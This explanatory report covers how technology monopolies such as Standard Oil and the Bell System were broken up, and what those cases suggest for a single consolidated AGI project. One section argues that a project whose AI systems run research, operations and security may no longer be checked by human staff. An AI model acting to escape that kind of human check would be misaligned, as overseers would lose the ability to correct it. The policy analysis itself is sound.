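# Historical Precedents for Undoing Technology Monopolies and Their Bearing on a Consolidated AI Project

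## What does undoing a technology monopoly mean?

A technology monopoly exists when one company or public body controls a technology that others need and can keep rivals out. Governments have ended several. In 1911 the United States Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of the Standard Oil trust. In 1984 American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) gave up its local telephone companies under a settlement with the Justice Department. In 2001 Intelsat, a treaty organization that ran a worldwide satellite network, became a private company. Other monopolies survived every attempt to end them, and some had already lost much of their power by the time a court was ready to act.

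Undoing a technology monopoly means ending its holder's sole control of the technology. This can happen through a breakup, forced opening of the technology to others, privatization with competition, or the loss of legal privileges. The company itself may survive, as AT&T and Intelsat did. Some writers on AI policy propose that a single project, rather than several competing companies, should train the most advanced AI systems. If such a project went wrong, somebody would have to undo it, and the old cases are the best record of how people have done that.

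### How a monopoly arises, and what the law forbids

In ordinary speech a monopolist has the whole market, but American courts require less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, describes a monopolist as a firm with "significant and durable market power", meaning it can raise prices or exclude competitors over the long term. Courts rarely find such power in a firm that makes less than half the sales in its market, and some have required a much larger share.

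How a firm got its monopoly largely determines how the monopoly can be undone. Some firms buy their competitors. Grinnell, a maker of plumbing supplies and fire sprinklers, came to control three alarm companies, two of which had bought thirty other firms. Together the three had over 87 percent of the national business in insurer-accredited alarm stations, according to the Supreme Court's 1966 opinion in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (reprinted by FindLaw). A patent, which gives an inventor the legal right to keep others from using an invention for a fixed term, can shut out rivals without any purchase. Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A telephone company that connects every household offers customers more people to call than a newcomer with better telephones and few subscribers. The state can also keep competitors out of a market. The Brookings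 Institution economist Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, recounts that the Federal Communications Commission began to admit new entrants to interstate telecommunications only in 1969.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, makes it a felony to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade, or to conspire to do so. Justia's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023) lists the penalties as a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and, for a person, a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The Grinnell opinion requires both monopoly power in some market and the willful acquisition or maintenance of that power, as distinct from growth through a better product, business acumen or historical accident. Having a monopoly is therefore not enough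 to break the law, and the government has to prove that the firm did something to shut others out. The FTC's examples include exclusive supply agreements, predatory pricing, refusal to deal, and tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another.

A firm that won and kept its monopoly by being better than its rivals has broken no law, and neither has a body that holds its monopoly by statute, so Section 2 of the Sherman Act offers little help against either. Ending such a monopoly takes a new statute or a successful rival.

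### Four ways out

Divestiture is the legally required separation of a firm's assets or subsidiaries into independently owned companies. It is the main form of structural remedy, meaning a court order that changes what a firm owns. A horizontal breakup produces several companies in the same line of business. A vertical breakup separates the stages of production, as when five decrees in the Paramount case separated the big film distributors from their theater chains.

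Divestiture addresses the source of a monopoly's power and, once complete, should need less policing, but it can be hard to decide where to divide the firm. Firms that grew by merger often still have divisions that match the original companies. A firm that grew from within may have no such divisions. Crandall notes that the trial judge in the United Shoe Machinery case resisted a breakup because the company had only one plant. Research companies pose the same problem because their staff can be hard to divide. The Justice Department's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report on single-firm cases that the department withdrew the following year, gives the example of staff who work in fully integrated teams. A court would have to decide which employees go to which successor, and a bad division could leave one of the new companies with no research arm.

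A conduct remedy leaves the firm whole and changes what it may do. The simplest kind bans the offending practice. Stronger versions impose duties, such as licensing patents to competitors or connecting them to the monopolist's network. (Crandall treats compulsory licensing as a separate category, since it gives competitors access to the source of the monopolist's power without changing who owns the firm.) The Justice Department thought that a ban alone might achieve little once a firm had deprived its rivals of economies of scale or network effects, because they would still be too small to compete. Duties to share are hard to administer because somebody has to supervise them and set the price, since a monopolist free to choose its own price could make access worthless. The settlement with Microsoft, for instance, required the company to share certain communications protocols with other software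 makers, and the department and the court relied on a forty-person technical committee to help enforce the settlement.

Either sort of remedy can follow a trial or come from a consent decree, which is a settlement between the government and the defendant that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T's breakup came from a consent decree, so a "court-ordered" divestiture is sometimes one the company agreed to.

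Legislatures can undo a monopoly without anyone first proving a violation. A statute can repeal an exclusive right, force a network open, or turn a public monopoly into a private company and let others compete with it, as happened with Intelsat. Competition is essential because a public monopoly sold whole to private owners is still a monopoly.

Finally, rivals or a new technology can erode a monopoly. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 for monopolizing the computer industry and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall writes, IBM sold none of the products it had offered in 1969 and was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers. Standard Oil, too, was losing business to newcomers in the western oil fields before the Supreme Court ruled. Erosion doesn't require a lawsuit or an act of Congress, but it does require someone outside the monopoly who is free and able to build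 a substitute.

### Four tests of success

A monopolist can lose a famous case and keep its monopoly. Four questions help to tell whether it did:

1. Did control of the technology pass into more than one set of hands?
2. Did rivals enter?
3. Did the old monopolist lose the power to exclude them?
4. Did the result last, or did the separated companies later merge again (recombination)?

The Supreme Court required something close to this in the Grinnell case, where it held that relief should "break up or render impotent the monopoly power". The case also shows why the first question is not enough by itself. The trial court had ordered Grinnell to give up its three alarm companies, which would have formally divided control. But the largest of them, American District Telegraph, had 73 percent of the market by itself, and in 92 of the 115 cities where it operated there was no other accredited station.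 Customers in those cities would have had the same single supplier under a different owner. The Supreme Court sent the case back for further divestiture.

A harder test is whether a remedy ends a monopoly over time. In 1953, a trial court found United Shoe Machinery guilty of monopolizing. It refused to divide the company into three, and instead imposed conduct terms and told both sides to report in 1965 on how the terms had worked. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968), the Supreme Court said that relief must end the illegal monopoly and leave in place no practices likely to bring it back. According to Justia's summary, the Court told the trial court to check whether the decree had done so and to change it if not. The company eventually had to spin off assets, fifteen years after the trial judge had refused to break it up.

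Crandall instead asks whether a decree raised output and lowered prices. That is the right question for consumer policy but less useful here, because a breakup can do economic harm and still end a monopoly, and a monopolist can cut its prices every year without giving up any control. Neither approach can show what would have happened without the remedy. If many rivals entered after a breakup, they might have entered anyway, and the Justice Department conceded that there is generally no way to find out.

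### The consolidated AI project

A consolidated AI project is the only project, whether run by a company, a government or a coalition, that trains the most advanced AI models in a country, a bloc or the world. The fullest discussion of the American version is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though writers differ on the exact threshold.) In a comment on the forum copy, Davidson specified that only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Other companies might still adapt the models and sell them. Rules about who may start a training run do not count as consolidation on this definition,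 although the commenter Davidson was answering had argued that sufficiently strict rules amount to much the same thing, because a central process would then decide who trains what.

Getting to one project would mean merging the existing ones or shutting down all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson expect either to require substantial US government involvement, possibly nationalization. Such a project would probably hold its monopoly by legal grant, and Section 2 does not cover monopolies of that kind.

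Supporters expect that one project would face less pressure to race and could give more time to safety. They also expect it to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights and enough computing power could run the model. Hadshar and Davidson lean against the idea, with little confidence, because it would concentrate so much power. As of October 2026, no such project exists, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies train models at or near the frontier.

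Forethought's note raises the question of what would hold a centralized project to its checks and balances after it had become very powerful. The older monopolies may have been held in check partly by the people they depended on. Oil and telephone companies needed engineers, clerks, line crews and lawyers, as well as cooperative suppliers and officials. Any of these people could testify, quit, take what they knew to a competitor, or carry out a court order that the owners disliked. If needing so many people's cooperation helped undo the old monopolies, this check may be weaker for a project whose AI systems did its research, ran its operations and guarded its computers, because it could lose most of its staff and carry on.

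This strong version of the worry rests on a historical claim that could be wrong. The workforce may have hardly mattered, and the old monopolies may have fallen because courts could use the police to enforce their rulings, or because new oil was found in Texas.

### A selected sample

Standard Oil and AT&T are famous partly because breakups like theirs are rare. In abstracts of antitrust cases from 1890 to 1996, Crandall found 423 monopolization cases that the government had won or settled and that had enough information to classify. The 336 civil cases among them ended in 172 conduct remedies, 69 compulsory licenses and 95 structural remedies. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, another paper from Brookings, also observes that conduct remedies have been the more common kind.

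Only 63 of the 95 cases classed as "structural" ended in divestiture or dissolution. Of those, 43 concerned coordination between firms, where a "breakup" could mean only closing a trade association, and another 17 involved mergers. The remaining three, under one percent of the civil cases, each broke up a single firm that had gained its power without conspiring or merging: IBM (in a suit filed in 1952), the Kansas City Star newspaper company, and AT&T. The count covers only government victories and settlements, so it leaves out suits the government lost or abandoned, such as the 1969 case against IBM, and monopolies that nobody sued.

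Crandall was not neutral, since he had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order when he published. He concluded that structural remedies had mostly failed. *The Structural Directive*, from the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, leans the other way and treats meaningful remedies as the whole point of bringing a case. But Crandall lists all 95 structural cases by name, and his count does not depend on his conclusion about whether they worked. Unexpectedly, he classifies Standard Oil, the most famous breakup, as a case of coordination between firms, because the trust was a collection of separate companies and the court left each of them intact.

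## How was Standard Oil broken up in 1911?

The companies that the Supreme Court separated in 1911 had come together over four decades. In 1870 John D. Rockefeller, his brother William and several associates merged three refining partnerships into the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, based in Cleveland. Refiners then earned most of their money from kerosene for lamps. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) summarizes the government's complaint, which alleged that by 1872 the group had bought all but three or four of Cleveland's thirty-five or forty refineries. The justices considered the corporate history proven beyond dispute but did not try to settle every charge about how Standard had treated its rivals.

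### Railroads, pipelines and the trust

Railroads gave Standard rebates, or partial refunds of the freight charge. Refiners who paid the full rate had trouble matching Standard's prices, and the government said that most of its competitors either joined the combination or went out of business. Standard also got control of the pipelines from the oil fields to the refining cities, including Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York. It produced very little crude oil itself, but the justices thought this hardly mattered because a company that controlled refining would inevitably have power over the price of crude as well.

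*Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) reports that Standard had at least 80 percent of American refining capacity by 1880. The government put Standard's share of the whole oil business at 90 percent, a figure later writers sometimes attribute to the Supreme Court.

Historians and economists still disagree about how much of this was unfair. *A New Gilded Age?* (Rincon-Cruz 2021), a skeptical paper from the Hoover Institution, notes that the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents to 7 cents between 1870 and 1890, while Standard's market share rose. It also relies on *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), for which McGee searched the court records for sales below cost and found that Standard did not let its agents sell at a loss. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that railroads commonly gave rebates to shippers of many goods.

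Falling prices are weaker evidence in Standard's favor than they seem. Scherer cites a 1907 study by the Bureau of Corporations, a federal investigative agency, which found that the gap between crude and refined prices narrowed most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard had any influence. In the early 1900s, Standard's refineries had about the same unit costs as those of its larger rivals.

By the early 1880s one group of owners held shares in dozens of companies in several states and needed a way to run them together. In January 1882 they set up a trust, in which the owners of forty companies handed their stock to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. Each certificate entitled its holder to a share of the profits of the whole business, and the trustees managed the companies as one.

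### Why Ohio's victory failed

On March 2, 1892, the Ohio Supreme Court declared the trust agreement void. The state had brought a quo warranto suit, which challenges a corporation's legal authority to do something. The court held that Standard of Ohio had no right to join the trust and that the agreement had created an unlawful monopoly.

The trustees announced a dissolution, but the federal government later charged that they only pretended to carry it out. The trust had controlled 84 companies. It transferred its stock in 64 of them to the remaining 20, which the trustees, their families and their associates virtually owned. Holders of trust certificates could exchange them for shares in the 20 companies, but few had any reason to. The journalist Ida Tarbell explains why in her 1904 history of the company, in a chapter that the Observatory republishes as *Chapter 18*. It took 194½ trust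 shares to get one full share in each company. Someone with 25 trust shares would have received only fractions, which paid no dividends, while the old certificates kept paying every quarter. The number of uncancelled trust shares stayed at 477,881 from November 1892 to March 1896, then fell by one that July because an independent refiner named George Rice had insisted on exchanging his.

Rice took his evidence to Ohio's attorney general, Frank Monnett, who began contempt proceedings in November 1897. Over the next three months the trustees cancelled 100,583 shares. Monnett then asked for Standard of Ohio's books to find out whether it was still paying money into the trust. The company's officers refused because the books might incriminate them under a new state antitrust law. After an anonymous tip, Monnett established that somebody had burned sixteen boxes of books from the Cleveland offices,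 though the officers said these were not the ones he wanted. The judges split three to three on the contempt charge. Monnett had also sued four Standard companies under the new law, but his term ended in January 1900 and his successor dropped the suits.

By then the owners had moved the business to New Jersey, which had just amended its corporation law. In 1899 they raised the capital of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey (Jersey Standard) from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its stock for the trust certificates. Jersey Standard became a holding company, a corporation that controls other companies by owning their shares. Ohio could threaten the charters of Ohio companies, but not those of corporations from other states. Ohio's 1892 judgment had also left the trust's income untouched, so the owners lost no income by waiting.

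### The federal case

Federal law applied in every state, but officials in Washington had to be willing to enforce it. The Sherman Act had been in force for eleven years when Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, after William McKinley's assassination. In February 1902 his attorney general announced a suit against Northern Securities, J. P. Morgan's railroad holding company. A Cato Institute study of share prices found that many of the firms whose shares did worst on bad news about McKinley's health also did badly when the government announced that suit. Investors apparently believed that enforcement depended on who was president.

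Tarbell's history helped turn the public against Rockefeller. In May 1906 the Bureau of Corporations reported that railroads were still giving Standard secret and preferential rates. On November 15 the government sued Jersey Standard, 70 other companies and partnerships, and seven individuals in the federal circuit court in St. Louis. A special examiner took evidence for most of the next two years, and the record grew to 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. Four judges heard the case in April 1909 and ruled for the government in November. They dismissed the charges against 33 of the companies, most of which sold natural gas or no longer existed.

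Standard's lawyers argued that its companies had never been competitors, because the same people had always owned them and had created the most important ones. They said that moving the shares into one holding company had therefore not ended any competition. They wrote that it was "a fiction" to call companies with the same owners potential rivals.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument on May 15, 1911. Chief Justice Edward White held that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, a standard known as the rule of reason, and that Standard's conduct failed even this more lenient test. He wrote that gathering so many companies under one corporation created a presumption that the owners meant to dominate the industry, and that their conduct over the years confirmed it. For example, they had divided the country into sales districts and assigned each to a single subsidiary.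 McGee's finding about predatory pricing barely weakens this reasoning, because White relied on the combination itself and on a long pattern of excluding competitors.

### How the court divided the company

The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in St. Louis, had already written the order that ended the combination. Its decree in *United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others* (1911) lists how much stock the parent held in each subsidiary, including $999,000 of Standard of Indiana's $1 million in capital stock and all $15 million of Standard of New York's.

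The judges barred Jersey Standard from voting these shares or using them to influence the subsidiaries, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends on them. They let Jersey Standard distribute the shares "ratably" to its own shareholders, meaning that someone who owned a tenth of Jersey Standard would get a tenth of its holding in every subsidiary. The judges also barred the defendants from rebuilding the combination through a new trust, a transfer of property between potential competitors, or an agreement on prices.

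The Supreme Court softened the order in three ways:

- It extended the deadline from thirty days to at least six months, which the lower court then counted from June 21, 1911.
- It lifted a ban on interstate trade during the transition, because a halt in oil shipments could have hurt the public.
- It read the ban on recombination as leaving room for ordinary contracts, such as an agreement between separately owned pipelines to form a through route.

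Jersey Standard distributed its shares in 33 subsidiaries, so that 34 separate companies existed where there had been one combination.

Ohio's failed dissolution had also offered the owners a proportional interest in each company, but it lacked the federal order's enforcement mechanism. In the 1890s, the trust certificates kept paying dividends until their holders exchanged them. In 1911, the court cut off the parent's income from its subsidiaries for as long as it kept their shares, and the owners could no longer escape by moving to another state. Standard's officers had to identify the shareholders and issue the new stock, but the owners had a strong financial reason to let them. This episode offers little evidence that a monopoly's staff can act as a check on its owners, since most of the pressure came from a rival, a journalist, elected officials and the courts.

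Standard was also unusually easy to divide because each subsidiary already had its own charter, stock and business. Ohio Oil produced crude, Buckeye Pipe Line moved it, and Solar Refining refined it. The judges therefore did not have to divide plants or employees among the companies.

But by using these existing boundaries, the court separated stages of production and sales territories more than it separated competitors. Eight of the 33 subsidiaries were pipeline companies, judging by their names. The marketing companies began with the sales districts the old combination had assigned them. To make several Standard companies compete for the same customers, the court would have had to divide businesses that were already operating as units.

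### Who owned the pieces

Jersey Standard had about 3,500 shareholders in 1899. Tarbell reported that its directors owned more than half the stock and that Rockefeller probably had nearly a third. After the dissolution, the same shareholders owned all 34 companies in the same proportions. The court had not fined them or made them sell anything, and they still had a claim on all the profits.

Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) report in *Titan Agonistes* that Rockefeller's personal fortune tripled after the order. They found no statistically significant abnormal returns, meaning gains or losses beyond what the general market would explain, around the major events of the case. If investors had expected the breakup to destroy monopoly profits, Standard's shares should have dropped at some point.

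The consumer advocate Nader writes in *‘Trustbusting’ Helps Consumers* that the value of the shareholders' stock rose 47 percent in the year after the breakup, against 7.6 percent for the Dow Jones industrial average. This doesn't contradict the finding about abnormal returns, because demand for gasoline was also growing quickly, and a comparison with the Dow can't separate that from the effect of the split. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was now praying for "another dissolution", according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*.

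Common ownership also weakened competition. Six years after the dissolution, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1917) reported to Congress that Standard companies still dominated the gasoline market, had divided the country among themselves and were not competing with one another. The 34 companies had separate boards of directors, but the FTC blamed the lack of competition on a fairly small group of capitalists who still owned most of the shares in each company. Standard's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that companies with the same owners don't naturally compete, and the FTC's findings support them on that narrow point.

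This kind of common ownership tends to fade as the original owners die, sell or give away their shares. In the 1920s, Jersey Standard's employees were about to own roughly 5 percent of its common stock, and Time reported that only John D. Rockefeller Jr. had a larger block. The decree did not require the original owners to give up their shares. A court that wanted independent owners sooner could have ordered the largest shareholders to sell their stock in all but one of any group of potential rivals.

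### New oil fields and the car

Taylor's *Do court-ordered breakups spur innovation?* puts Standard's share of crude oil refining at about three-fourths in the years before the breakup, down from between 80 and 90 percent in earlier decades. In 1919 its successors together refined 44 percent. The figures come from different sources and don't all measure the same thing, but the decline seems to have sped up after 1911.

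The main rival explanation is the discovery of new oil fields. Crandall's *If It Ain’t Broke, Don’t Break It Up* (2000) argues that the industry was already becoming competitive as production moved to Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California, where Standard had less power. The new wells produced so much oil that its price was falling before the case ended, and Crandall finds no measurable effect of the breakup on oil production, crude prices or refined-product prices. Two of the strongest newcomers, Gulf and the Texas Company (later Texaco), grew out of the 1901 oil discovery at Spindletop, Texas.

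Meanwhile, the car created a new market for gasoline. Scherer reports that American factories made 43,000 passenger cars in 1907 and 356,000 in 1912. Gasoline, until then a nearly worthless by-product, became valuable while electric light was replacing kerosene. Standard had built its monopoly around kerosene, and newcomers could compete for gasoline customers whom nobody had served before.

Crandall is probably right about prices, but independent companies did not necessarily control the new oil. The government had charged that Standard was building or buying refineries and pipelines in California, Kansas and Oklahoma, and the St. Louis judges found that its companies operated in nearly all of the new producing states. A later FTC report, which United Press covered in *Says Standard Sets Oil Price*, identified two former subsidiaries, Standard of Indiana and Prairie Oil, as dominant in the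 mid-continent field's crude and gasoline markets. Independent producers followed Standard of Indiana's gasoline prices. If the holding company had survived, it might have kept absorbing newcomers in these fields, though nobody can show that it would have succeeded.

The dissolution probably also reduced the successdoors' power to keep local rivals out, even while they avoided competing with each other. Government lawyers had argued that Standard could sell cheaply where it faced competition and recover the money by charging more elsewhere. McGee disputes that Standard sold below cost, but a national company could at least accept thin profits in one district for longer than a regional company could. Taylor adds that each successor was confined to its own district and so was more vulnerable to local competitors.

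### The invention that headquarters turned down

The best evidence that the decree mattered comes from a refinery at Whiting, Indiana. Around 1909, William Burton, head of production at Standard of Indiana, invented a thermal cracking process, which used heat to break heavy oil molecules into lighter ones and so got more gasoline from each barrel of crude. His company asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop it. That equaled the subsidiary's entire nominal capital, but it was a small fraction of the roughly $45 million that the Standard group was paying in dividends each year when Tarbell wrote. Headquarters refused because it considered the process too risky.

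After Standard of Indiana became independent, its managers went ahead with the Burton process without anyone's permission. The company licensed the process widely, and refiners used it to produce 91 million barrels of gasoline between 1913 and 1920. Headquarters might have changed its mind as demand for gasoline grew, but the case shows one way the dissolution helped. When an industry has one decision-maker, a single refusal can stop a good idea, whereas after the breakup an idea could go ahead if any one of 34 companies was willing to pay for it.

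Evidence from the whole industry is less clear. Scherer found that refining patents did not increase during Standard's dominance and rose substantially after the dissolution. Standard companies had received at most 12 percent of the refining patents issued between 1875 and 1899. But the increase after the breakup also coincided with the boom in cars.

Taylor tried to separate the two explanations statistically. In data from 1876 to 1922, he found no sign that the breakup increased patenting, but patents rose strongly with oil output from two years earlier. Over a longer period ending in 1957, there were about 72 more refining patents a year after the breakup than his other variables predict. That estimate uses only 26 observations, and Taylor warns that he can't reliably distinguish the effect of the breakup from a general upward trend. Demand seems to have mattered more in the first decade,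 and the breakup may have helped later.

### The pieces that merged again

Some of the companies eventually merged despite the ban on recombination. In March 1930, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, the government went back to the court in Missouri with a petition under the old case to stop a merger between Standard of New York and Vacuum Oil, another former subsidiary. The government lost, and the two companies merged in 1931 to form what later became Mobil. Jersey Standard, later renamed Exxon, merged with Mobil in 1999.

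Some other successors also combined, and Today in History's *Supreme Court Breaks Standard Oil* describes ExxonMobil and Chevron as the results of these mergers. But BP, a British company that had never belonged to Rockefeller, acquired Standard of Indiana, by then called Amoco. ExxonMobil reunited three of the most important pieces of the 1911 breakup, but it did not recover the old monopoly because by 1999 it faced other large private oil companies and national producers that controlled much of the world's crude.

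## Why did the Bell System agree to be divided in 1984?

Unlike Standard Oil, AT&T held its monopoly with the government's approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights advocacy group, traces this arrangement to the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, which let AT&T keep its monopoly in return for universal service. Lawmakers thought only a single network could connect every telephone to every other, according to History News Network's *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley*. State commissions came to regulate local service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated calls between states. Long-distance charges helped keep local rates low.

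The Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, had about a million employees by the 1970s. Its operating companies ran the lines into homes and offices, the Long Lines division carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts Bell's share at more than 85 percent of local service, about 85 percent of long distance and 82 percent of telephone equipment.

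Bell's power in long distance and equipment came from its local lines. A company that made telephones or carried long-distance calls could not reach customers without connecting to those lines, and Bell competed with it in both businesses. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that regulation may have increased Bell's incentive to shut rivals out. Bell could not freely raise its local rates, but it could earn more in less regulated markets by keeping competitors out. The FCC was supposed to prevent this.

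### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department first tried to divide the Bell System in January 1949. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies, and to license its patents for reasonable royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, recount that the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, backed AT&T's request to freeze the case during the Korean War. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later told the attorney general that separating Western Electric from Bell would be against the country's vital interests. In 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept, and the consent decree of January 24, 1956 was broadly similar.

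Under the decree, AT&T kept Western Electric. In exchange, it had to license its 7,820 existing patents royalty-free and its future ones for a reasonable fee, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A company spokesman said the lost royalties would not significantly affect revenue. In 1959, a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether making Bell's patents free led others to build on them. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the 1949 suit with other patents from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on, so extra citations suggest that more people were using Bell's work. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Over roughly the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than the comparison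 group predicts. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

None of this increase came from telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had sued over. About 58 percent of the patents had their main use in other industries, where Bell sold nothing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit and Bell's liberal licensing with letting the commercial semiconductor industry get started. But somebody who used Bell's patents to build a better telephone would have struggled to sell it, because the operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other makers.

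Citations are a rough measure, because patent examiners add some of them and many patented inventions never become products. Still, the contrast between industries is hard to explain unless Bell's control of the network mattered, since the decree gave rivals access to the technology but not to the customers. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), has the same result.

### Carterfone and MCI

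The FCC opened the network gradually. Until 1968, AT&T let customers attach only AT&T-supplied equipment to its lines, arguing that other equipment might harm the quality of service. The FCC struck down this restriction in its Carterfone decision, named after a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. Customers could now attach anything that did not harm the system.

AT&T responded by requiring anyone who used outside equipment to also have a "protective connecting arrangement", which the local Bell company would supply, install and maintain. The FCC eventually overturned this rule too and set up a registration program for equipment. By 1984, thousands of firms were making devices for customers to plug in, according to *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984), a Congressional Research Service report.

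Long distance was harder to open to competition than telephone equipment. The FCC began to admit newcomers such as MCI in 1969, but shortly before the breakup they had only about 8 percent of intercity revenue. Most of them owned lines between cities but no local lines. Once the FCC had set a technical standard, a customer could plug in another company's telephone without Bell's help, but MCI needed a Bell company to connect its calls at both ends.

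### From the lawsuit to the settlement

The Justice Department sued again on November 20, 1974. It accused AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs of conspiring to monopolize long-distance service, customers' equipment, and the switching and transmission equipment that telephone companies buy. According to Gilroy, the main charges were that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers or had given them inferior connections at questionable rates, and that it had used revenue from its monopoly services to underprice them. The department also accused Bell of steering its operating companies toward Western Electric and withholding technical information that other manufacturers needed.

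Bell's local monopoly was lawful, so the government challenged how Bell used it. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* summarizes the theory that a firm breaks the law if it uses a lawful monopoly to impede competition in a related market, and that a firm that controls a bottleneck must give its competitors access on equal terms.

The trial began in 1981 under William Baxter, a Stanford law professor serving as an assistant attorney general in the Reagan administration. He thought the problem was that a regulated monopoly was also allowed to operate in competitive markets. Such a company can charge its regulated customers for the costs of its competitive business and give its rivals worse connections than it gives itself, and regulators then have to detect these abuses. Baxter wanted to remove the motive for them by putting the local monopoly into companies with no stake in long distance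 or manufacturing.

Some years later, Baxter and AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, described the bargaining in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*. In April 1981, AT&T's general counsel asked Baxter what it would take to settle. Baxter said AT&T would have to spin off all its local operating companies. The lawyer laughed and said he wouldn't even raise it with his management.

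AT&T's position weakened that autumn. After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked Judge Harold Greene to dismiss the case. He refused on September 11, though he struck out some of the government's claims about pricing and markets, according to the Online Archive of California's list of case papers. Greene later insisted he had decided only that the government had made a case AT&T needed to answer. But AT&T's managers concluded from his rulings and questions that he would probably make the company give up Western Electric, perhaps in several pieces.

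As with Standard Oil, the outcome depended a lot on who held office. The Defense Department again opposed the suit on national security grounds, and this time the Commerce Department opposed it too. The attorney general had yielded to the national security argument in the 1950s, but Baxter did not, and he promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs".

Brown called divestiture the "least worst" of his choices. He had spent years seeking a compromise in Congress, but each bill got worse for AT&T as legislators worked on it. Justice Department lawyers had also drafted detailed conduct rules, such as which Bell units could talk to each other, and AT&T's managers nicknamed two of these drafts Quagmires I and II. The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, which it badly wanted to enter. Even if AT&T had won in court, its competitors could have kept fighting it at the FCC and in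 Congress. Brown also said he did not want lawyers to reorganize the largest company in the world.

Baxter proposed that AT&T give up the local companies, in a separation it could carry out itself. In return, AT&T would keep Western Electric, most of Bell Labs and the long-distance network, and would be free of the 1956 restrictions. The two sides announced the settlement on January 8, 1982, the same day the Justice Department dropped its case against IBM.

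AT&T may have given up more than a court would have taken. Baxter guessed that Greene would have ordered a "ceremonial fracturing" of Western Electric and the loss of a few operating companies. Greene said he did not know how he would have ruled. The threat of a verdict led AT&T to negotiate, but it accepted the largest breakup on offer because it could keep the businesses it cared about most. Standard Oil's owners also kept their wealth after their company's breakup, although they had not consented to it.

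### The terms of the decree

The Tunney Act, a 1974 law, required Greene to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. He received over six hundred comments, many objecting to parts of the settlement, according to *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (Greene, 1983), the published version of his August 1982 opinion. He could not rewrite the decree, but he could refuse to approve it, and he used that power to obtain ten changes. He approved the modified decree on August 24, 1982. Lawyers call it the Modification of Final Judgment because it technically amended the 1956 decree.

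The later reorganization plan grouped the 22 local companies under seven regional ones: Ameritech, Bell Atlantic, BellSouth, NYNEX, Pacific Telesis, Southwestern Bell and U.S. West. It also divided Bell's territory into 161 local areas. The regional companies could carry calls within an area, and AT&T and its competitors carried calls between areas.

| Part of the Bell System | Owner from January 1, 1984 |
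|---|---|
| Local lines and exchanges | Regional companies |
| Long-distance network | AT&T |
| Western Electric | AT&T |
| Bell Labs | AT&T, except for work on local exchanges |
| Telephones already installed on customers' premises | AT&T |
| Cellular service | Regional companies |
| Yellow Pages directories | Regional companies |
| The Bell name, with a few exceptions | Regional companies |

The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier access equal in type, quality and price to what AT&T received. They had to start offering it by September 1, 1984, extend it to a third of their lines a year later, and cover all their lines by September 1986. Small exchanges and those with old electromechanical switches could get more time if converting them would cost more than the benefit to users justified.

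Equal access would mean little if the regional companies soon had their own long-distance businesses to favor, so the decree barred them from carrying calls between the local areas, manufacturing equipment, or selling information services. These line-of-business limits made the local monopoly a separate industry, which is why people called Baxter's approach a quarantine.

Greene loosened the quarantine by letting the regional companies sell telephones, though not make them, and by giving them the Yellow Pages, whose profits could help hold down local rates. They could also ask him to lift a restriction if they showed there was "no substantial possibility" that they could use their local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Greene barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years, because he worried about one company controlling both the news and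 the wires that carried it.

Baxter thought these exceptions ruined the design. He had wanted a clean separation, after which the court would withdraw and leave the FCC in charge. Instead, he said, the regional companies saw that Greene was open to petitions and kept filing them, so the industry had two regulators. Greene answered that the companies would have petitioned just as often under a stricter decree, and that the decree Baxter signed had given the court continuing jurisdiction. The companies probably would have petitioned anyway, since some of them attacked the restrictions in court almost at once, but Greene's willingness to grant waivers may have encouraged them.

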